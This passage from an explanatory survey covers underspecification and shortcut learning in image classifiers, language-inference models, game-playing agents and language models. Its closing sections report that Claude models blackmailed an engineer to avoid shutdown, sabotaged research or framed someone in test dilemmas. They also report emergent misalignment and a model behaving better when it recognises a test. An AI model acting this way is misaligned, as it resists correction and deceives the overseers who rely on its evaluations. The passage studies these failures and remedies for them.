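| Falling line | features that help in training mislead in use | favours the wrong models |

In a structural conflict, where the best held-out predictor uses the shortcut, one would expect out-of-distribution accuracy to fall as held-out accuracy rises. In that case, a designer who first discards every model with slightly lower held-out accuracy may discard the models that do best out of distribution.

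Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad are right about the general case, but Miller and colleagues show that the necessary assumption often holds. A designer can check whether it holds with a small labelled sample from the place where the model will be used. On Camelyon17, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad set aside 1% of the new hospital's images, fewer than 1,000. The models' accuracies on this sample correlated at 0.9987 with their accuracies on the hospital's test data. A sample from a different new hospital worked much less well, because different models did best there.

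### Keeping several models instead of choosing one

If the designer has no labels from where the model will be used, they can keep several models and average their predictions. When a model that relies on shape and one that relies on position disagree with equal confidence, the average favors neither answer. An operator can take this as a signal to check the input, though it doesn't show which answer is right. Pagliardini and colleagues trained groups of four networks on five classes of photographs and tested them on unfamiliar classes. Groups trained to disagree mostly gave their chosen class a probability below 0.7, while ordinary groups often gave it more than 0.9. On familiar classes, the groups trained to disagree were 91.2% accurate, compared with 92% for ordinary groups.

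Selecting a single model still makes sense when one is clearly better than the others. D'Amour and colleagues point out that some models with good held-out accuracy do badly on changed data, so an average that includes them may do worse than one carefully chosen model.

*Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (Shamsi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to test-time adaptation, which changes some of a network's weights as unlabelled inputs arrive. The aim is usually to reduce the entropy of the network's predictions, making them more confident. Without labels, many different adjustments can achieve this equally well. The researchers ran one adaptation method, DeYO, five times on heavily blurred photographs, changing only the seed.

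| Run | Final entropy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.247 | 45.1% |
| 2 | 0.241 | 34.6% |
| 3 | 0.245 | 41.8% |
| 4 | 0.249 | 32.9% |
| 5 | 0.244 | 37.5% |

The run with the lowest entropy had the second-lowest accuracy, so choosing by entropy would have been a mistake.

Shamsi and colleagues instead adapt *K* copies of the network together and combine their predictions. The copies share most of their weights and differ only in the normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network. Adaptation minimises

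(1/K) Σᵢ ℓ(X; θᵢ) + λ·Ω(θ₁, …, θ_K),

where ℓ is the entropy loss of copy *i* on the inputs X, θᵢ is that copy's normalisation weights, and Ω is a term meant to keep the copies different. One version of Ω rewards different predictions. Another is meant to penalise copies whose input gradients point the same way, and it stabilised adaptation most. The published formula for that version has a minus sign that would reward aligned gradients, so anyone implementing it should follow the description instead.

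On damaged ImageNet photographs, the method improved on existing ones by 3% to 4% when several kinds of damage were mixed, by 2% to 3% when images arrived one at a time, and by 1% to 2.5% when the class frequencies changed. Much of the gain may come simply from using several copies. With images arriving one at a time, several copies without the extra term raised a vision transformer's average accuracy by 2.23% over DeYO. These gains are small compared with the 12-point range across the five single runs. A designer who can obtain even a few reliable labels may do better by using them to choose a model.

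## Underspecified training of language models and agents

The same words carry a sentence's topic, tone, grammar and meaning, so an experimenter can't blank one of these the way they could blank a colour plane or half of an image. An agent, a system that chooses actions in an environment, sees scenes in which certain objects always appear together. If a cue in the wording, a topic, or an object that always accompanies the reward occurs with the intended feature throughout training, some combinations of the two are missing from the data, as they were for stars and moons.

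| Training | Intended rule | Another rule that fits | Missing or rare combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether one sentence implies another | compare the meanings | look for shared words | same words, different meaning |
| A video game with a coin at the end of every level | get the coin | reach the end | a coin somewhere else |
| Safety training on ordinary chats | behave well everywhere | behave well in chats | a dilemma in which the model can act through software tools |

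### Shared words in place of meaning

In natural language inference, a model must decide whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* that models did this by checking whether the premise contained all the words of the hypothesis. A model using this check would correctly conclude that "The nurse in the hall thanked the pilot" implies "The nurse thanked the pilot", but it would also wrongly conclude that "The nurse thanked the pilot" implies "The pilot thanked the nurse".

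They counted how often this shortcut and two narrower versions gave the right answer in MNLI, a standard training set of 392,702 sentence pairs. Each row of the table below includes the pairs in the rows under it.

| What the premise contains | Shortcut right | Shortcut wrong | Predictivity where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the words of the hypothesis | 2,158 | 261 | 89% |
| The hypothesis as an unbroken run of words | 1,274 | 72 | 95% |
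| The hypothesis as a complete grammatical unit | 1,004 | 58 | 95% |

This is the intermediate case, in which the intended feature always predicts the correct label and the shortcut usually does. The 261 examples where the shortcut is wrong make up less than 0.1% of the training set. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, so a model could handle them with a second shortcut that predicts a contradiction whenever it finds this pattern.

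McCoy and colleagues built the HANS test set to check whether models rely on shared words or on meaning. It contains 30,000 new sentence pairs generated from templates, and the shortcuts give the right answer for only half of them. They tested four models trained on MNLI, including BERT, which scored 84% on the ordinary test. All four were almost always right when the premise implied the hypothesis. When it did not, their accuracy was mostly below 10%, compared with 50% for guessing.

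The sentences are harder than those in MNLI, since crowd workers were right only 76% of the time. But the workers did about equally well on both halves, so difficulty alone does not explain why the models' errors nearly all went in one direction.

BERT scored 0% on pairs that swapped subject and object. An earlier study had found that the same pretrained model did well on subject-verb agreement, which requires telling subjects from objects. The model probably already had the information it needed, but training on MNLI did little to make the model use it. On some other sentence types where relying on shared words fails, BERT scored 39% or 49%, so it did not rely on them uniformly.

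McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 pairs like those in HANS to the training data, increasing its size by about 8%. After training on this larger set, three of the four models did very well on HANS. The fourth did badly on pairs where the answer depended on word order, which it could not represent. BERT's score on the ordinary test hardly changed, at 84.4%.

To check whether the models had only memorised the templates, the researchers withheld some sentence types from the added data. BERT did well on several of these types but scored 0% on one, passive sentences that do imply the hypothesis. The added data still contained many passive sentences that did not imply the hypothesis, so BERT had probably learned a new shortcut, that a passive premise never implies the hypothesis.

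### The coin at the end of the level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game for measuring how well agents cope with levels they have not seen. The agent starts at the far left, avoids obstacles and monsters, and earns a reward only by collecting a coin at the far right. A program can generate any number of levels, but the coin is always at the far right, so training on more levels cannot distinguish the goal "get the coin" from "reach the end".

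In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on video game levels where a coin was always at the end, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still dodged the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Agents missed the coin far less often when just 2% of their training levels had it in a random place.

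That is a much smaller share than Kirichenko and colleagues' networks needed on coloured digits. This may be because a network can memorise a few unusual pictures, whereas an agent that encounters many different levels gains more from a rule that works in all of them.

Varying an object's position even partially during training can be enough for an agent to learn to seek the object rather than its usual location. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level could collect coins anywhere. Agents in mazes needed more variation. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find a piece of cheese in the top right corner, then spread the cheese over larger and larger regions around that corner. The agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

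*CoinRun* (2023) first trained an agent on the usual levels, then let it continue learning on levels with the coin elsewhere, without any information about the reward there. This agent went for the coin. Like DivDis for classifiers, the method needs no labels from the new setting, but it does need examples in which the two features do not coincide.

In another maze, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agent chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. This preference for colour over shape matches Hermann and Lampinen's finding for image networks, but one pair of objects is weak evidence for a general preference.

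### Wrong feature or wrong goal

A classifier that uses position instead of shape mislabels individual pictures, whereas the CoinRun agent uses what it has learned about jumping and avoiding monsters to reach the wrong place over many steps. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation and distinguish it from capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. They argue that goal misgeneralisation may be more dangerous, because a capable agent with the wrong goal can bring about far worse outcomes than an incompetent one.

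Their formal definition compares two explanations of a trajectory τ, the sequence of states and actions an agent produces. One explanation is that the agent was pursuing some reward function *R*. The other is that it was following some fixed policy *d* with no goal behind it:

p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R)·η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d)·η(d)

Here η is the prior probability of each reward function or policy. Goal misgeneralisation occurs if the agent gets low reward in the new environment and p_agent(τ) is larger on average than p_device(τ).

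Langosco and colleagues tried this calculation in a small grid where the goal could be any accessible square. It gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy was pursuing a goal when the policy walked reliably to the goal's old position, and 0.07 when the policy got stuck after its starting point moved. Nobody can carry out the calculation in a game like CoinRun, so a person has to judge what the agent seems to be doing.

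Even then the goal can be hard to identify. "Move right" and "go to the end wall" lead to the same behaviour in ordinary levels. To tell them apart, the researchers made the wall permeable, and the agent walked through it all 114 times it got there. But the critic, which estimates future reward and guides training, gave the highest values to positions at the wall, and a coin made no clear difference to its estimates. The two parts of the system had thus learned different features instead of the coin.

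An agent can also learn the wrong goal when no single object always marks the reward. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in a game that rewarded it for using keys to open chests. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent still collected all the keys before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless.

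The distinction between a wrong feature and a wrong goal is not sharp. The agent that chose the yellow gem used the wrong feature to recognise its target but still navigated to it successfully. An agent arguably has a wrong goal when the wrong feature determines where it goes and the features it uses to get there still work. A classifier has no comparable division between choosing a destination and reaching it, which is why Langosco and colleagues consider the two kinds of failure difficult to separate in supervised learning.

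This problem also differs from a badly chosen reward, which an agent can exploit to score highly. The CoinRun agent scored poorly on a reward that matched what its designers wanted.

### Removing a concept during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning continues training an existing model on a smaller dataset, and more than one rule can easily fit a small dataset. If the designer cannot add examples in which the rules conflict, they can instead change what the model is able to use while it learns, as Casademunt, Juang and colleagues proposed in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (2025).

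They look for directions in the model's internal activations that correspond to a concept. One way is to compare the activations before and after ordinary fine-tuning and find the main directions of change. Another is a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many separate parts. Someone then reads the texts that activate each direction most strongly and decides which concepts are unwanted. Finally, the researchers fine-tune the original model again while removing those directions from every activation *h*:

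h′ = h − Σᵢ (h·vᵢ)vᵢ,

where the *v*ᵢ are unwanted directions of length 1 at right angles to one another. If *h* is (3, 1) and the unwanted direction is (1, 0), what remains is (0, 1). The unwanted concept can no longer reduce the training loss, so the model has to fit the labels with something else. After training, the model runs without the removal.

They tested the method on three tasks. Two were multiple-choice tasks whose training examples fitted both an intended and an unintended rule. The third was emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. The method reduced these misaligned answers about tenfold without worsening performance on the training task.

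The method removes a direction from the model's activations throughout training. It needs no training examples on which the intended and unintended rules disagree, which is a clear advantage over most remedies for image classifiers. But someone has to recognise the unwanted concept, and checking the result still requires such examples. If the intended feature lies partly along the removed direction, the method damages that feature too.

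### Shortcuts in a model's own working

In chain-of-thought reasoning, a language model writes every intermediate step into one growing text, and each new word can depend on anything in that text. A recursive language model instead opens a fresh context for each subproblem and passes back only the answer. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on the same arithmetic expressions, with answers modulo 10, using the same six-layer transformer.

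Both models were nearly perfect on new expressions of the kind they had trained on. The researchers then added a cue to the full text that always accompanied the right answer in training but no longer predicted it at test time. The recursive model could not see the cue.

| Planted cue | Chain of thought, link intact | Chain of thought, link broken | Answers that followed the cue | Recursive model, link broken |
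|---|---|---|---|---|
| A value returned deep in the calculation | 100.0% | 7.0% | 92.7% | 87.3% |
| A hidden intermediate number | 99.7% | 0.3% | 99.3% | 86.0% |
| A combination of distant values | 100.0% | 10.3% | 88.0% | 95.7% |
| A combination of values near the answer | 100.0% | 1.0% | 79.7% | 99.7% |
| A combination of values weighted by position | 100.0% | 14.7% | 69.7% | 97.0% |
| Whether the answer stood at an odd or even position | 100.0% | 9.7% | 90.3% | 99.7% |

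The fourth column makes this good evidence of shortcut learning because it shows that, with the planted cues, most wrong answers were exactly the ones the cue predicted. A low score alone could mean that the changed texts confused the model. In a separate test on calculations 1.25 to 1.5 times as long as any in training, the chain-of-thought model's accuracy fell to 24.5% while the recursive model's stayed at 99.3%, but we can't tell from the chain-of-thought model's errors what rule it had learned.

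Yang and colleagues explain the result with a learner that picks the shortest rule consistent with its data, much like the compression account of Marty and colleagues. If the true rule takes *K* bits to describe, then with probability 1 − δ the learner's error on data like its *n* training examples is at most

(K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n.

For a rule of 1,000 bits, 100,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.7%. It holds whether the learner found the true rule or a shorter one that happens to fit the examples, so it does not limit the error on data from a different distribution.

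They also prove that a shortcut of this kind must fail on familiar subproblems. Suppose the rule learned from the full text is shorter than any rule that reads only the subproblem and fits the training data. If its answers did not depend on the surrounding text, it would also fit the training data when it read only the subproblem, which contradicts the assumption that every such rule is longer. So for at least one subproblem, the model answers correctly when the subproblem appears in a training text but gives a different answer when it receives the subproblem alone.

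The recursive model's success is less surprising, since a model cannot use a cue that is missing from its input. Hiding the rest of the text helps only if the designer knows that the answer depends on nothing outside the subproblem, and it does not prevent shortcuts within the subproblem. The experiments also used small transformers and artificial expressions, as in the work on parity features, so a large pretrained model may learn different rules.

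### How far alignment training reaches

Alignment training is meant to make a model behave as its developers intend in every situation, including ones nobody listed. Anthropic found in 2025 that its Claude 4 sometimes did harmful things in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to correct this by fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on several kinds of data. They measured how often the model took the harmful option in three dilemmas involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

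| Fine-tuning data | Amount of text | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|
| None added | | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the model behaves well | about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with responses that reason more about ethics | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| More of these | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to people who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

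The advice data look much less like the test than the dilemmas do, because a person faces the choice and the model only discusses it. Yet training on them produced the same result with about a twenty-eighth as many tokens (words or parts of words).

Training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in a broader, held-out automated audit, while the model trained on advice did best of those compared. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on test-like cases is risky because it makes the problem harder to detect without doing much to solve it.

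Training on material that didn't resemble the test also helped. When the researchers trained a model on stories about AIs that behave admirably and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and act, its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Adding descriptions of software tools to ordinary safety training brought another improvement, even though the tools were of no use for the requests.

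Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that in Anthropic's experience alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

Other results from the same company show fixes that do generalize beyond the training setup. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents design training methods to reduce ten failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not trained against, in multi-turn audits, and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

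These findings are compatible because Chen and colleagues gave their agents a narrower task. Each agent worked on one well-defined failure and had to improve several benchmarks at once. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) lists three benchmarks for privacy violations, for example, and a rule that exploits the wording of one is less likely to work on all three. Generalizing a fix to a fourth privacy test is also a much smaller step than generalizing good character to every situation.

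### What underspecification explains, and what it does not

Underspecification explains the gap between the dilemmas and the audit well. A set of dilemmas in which the model behaves well fits both the rule "act ethically" and the rule "refuse blackmail in stories about being shut down". Earlier safety training consisted almost entirely of chats without tools, so it could not distinguish "behave well" from "behave well when there are no tools". Adding tools to those chats supplied the missing combination of safety training and tools, and behaviour improved.

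Underspecification also plausibly explains why training on responses with explanations helps, though Kutasov and colleagues did not test this directly. When a response gives reasons, the model has to predict the reasons as well as the decision. A rule that only detects a familiar plot can't do that, so fewer rules fit the data.

They propose that where safety training gives no guidance, the model falls back on what it learned from its original training text, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. In support, they found that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This explanation complements underspecification, because the safety training data leave the model's behavior open and pretraining determines it, much as simplicity or signal strength determines which feature an image network uses.

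Underspecification does not explain all of the findings. A model trained on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in similar dilemmas still took the harmful option 15% of the time. These dilemmas were too close to the training data for underspecification to explain the failure, which suggests that the examples were weak or poorly chosen. The quality of the responses also mattered. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote the advice to match its constitution, harmful choices rose from about 1% to 19%. The comparison between teaching cases and teaching principles is therefore partly one between ordinary responses and carefully revised ones.

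A model may also behave well because it recognises a test. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed misaligned behaviour in 0% of cases on one evaluation, but in about 8% once researchers had suppressed its internal representation of being in a test. Looking like a test would then be a shortcut feature, and training on test-like dilemmas might strengthen it. But part of the 8% could come from the suppression itself, because changing a model's activations puts it in an unfamiliar state, just as blacking out a patch of an image does to an image network.

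Researchers could separate these explanations by writing responses of equal quality for several contexts, varying only which contexts appear in training, and testing the models on the contexts left out.

### Which measurements carry over to text

| Measurement | In an environment | In text |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting inputs | move the object | write new sentences |
| Training on one part alone | hide the rest of the scene | possible if the input has separate parts |
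| Blanking a feature | make the object invisible | rarely changes one feature only |
| Shuffling a feature | place the object at random | often produces nonsense or changes the right answer |
| Forecast from the agreement rate | possible if the designer knows the new levels | possible for labelled tasks, very hard for open conversation |

Test inputs where the features conflict carry over best to language models, but they must be written carefully. McCoy and colleagues used only nouns and verbs that made sense together, so that a model could not reject a hypothesis for being absurd. They also chose verbs that appeared at least 50 times in the training data in each grammatical pattern the test required. Without such controls, a model could answer wrongly because a sentence was unfamiliar rather than because it relied on a shortcut.

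As a counterpart to the single-channel baseline, researchers in natural language inference have trained models on the hypothesis without the premise. These models did far better than chance, but as with images, this does not show what a model trained on the whole input relies on.

Deletion is the least reliable tool. Deleting "not" from "The bridge is not safe" removes a cue for contradiction, but it also reverses the meaning, so the right answer may change. Deleting a name leaves a shorter and perhaps ungrammatical sentence. Adding text can isolate a cue better. McCoy and colleagues describe an earlier test that appended "and true is true" to the hypothesis, which lowers the share of its words that also appear in the premise without changing the right answer. But the phrase is odd, which may itself affect the model. Appending it to the premise as well would restore the overlap and keep the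 oddness, so comparing the two versions would isolate the effect of shared words.

In an environment, researchers can come closer to truly blanking out a feature. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent that could not see the coin would run into it by accident. Their agents missed the coin slightly less often than such an agent would, even when it had always been at the end of the level in training, so the coin may have had some influence on them. Small differences like this need careful interpretation. *CoinRun* suggests that a 3.63% advantage for its own standard agent may have come only from skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends.

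Researchers can also ask language models what they would do or read their written reasoning, which gives them evidence they can't get from image networks. Neither replaces a test of behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues found that models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked "what do you think". Written reasoning is also becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down.
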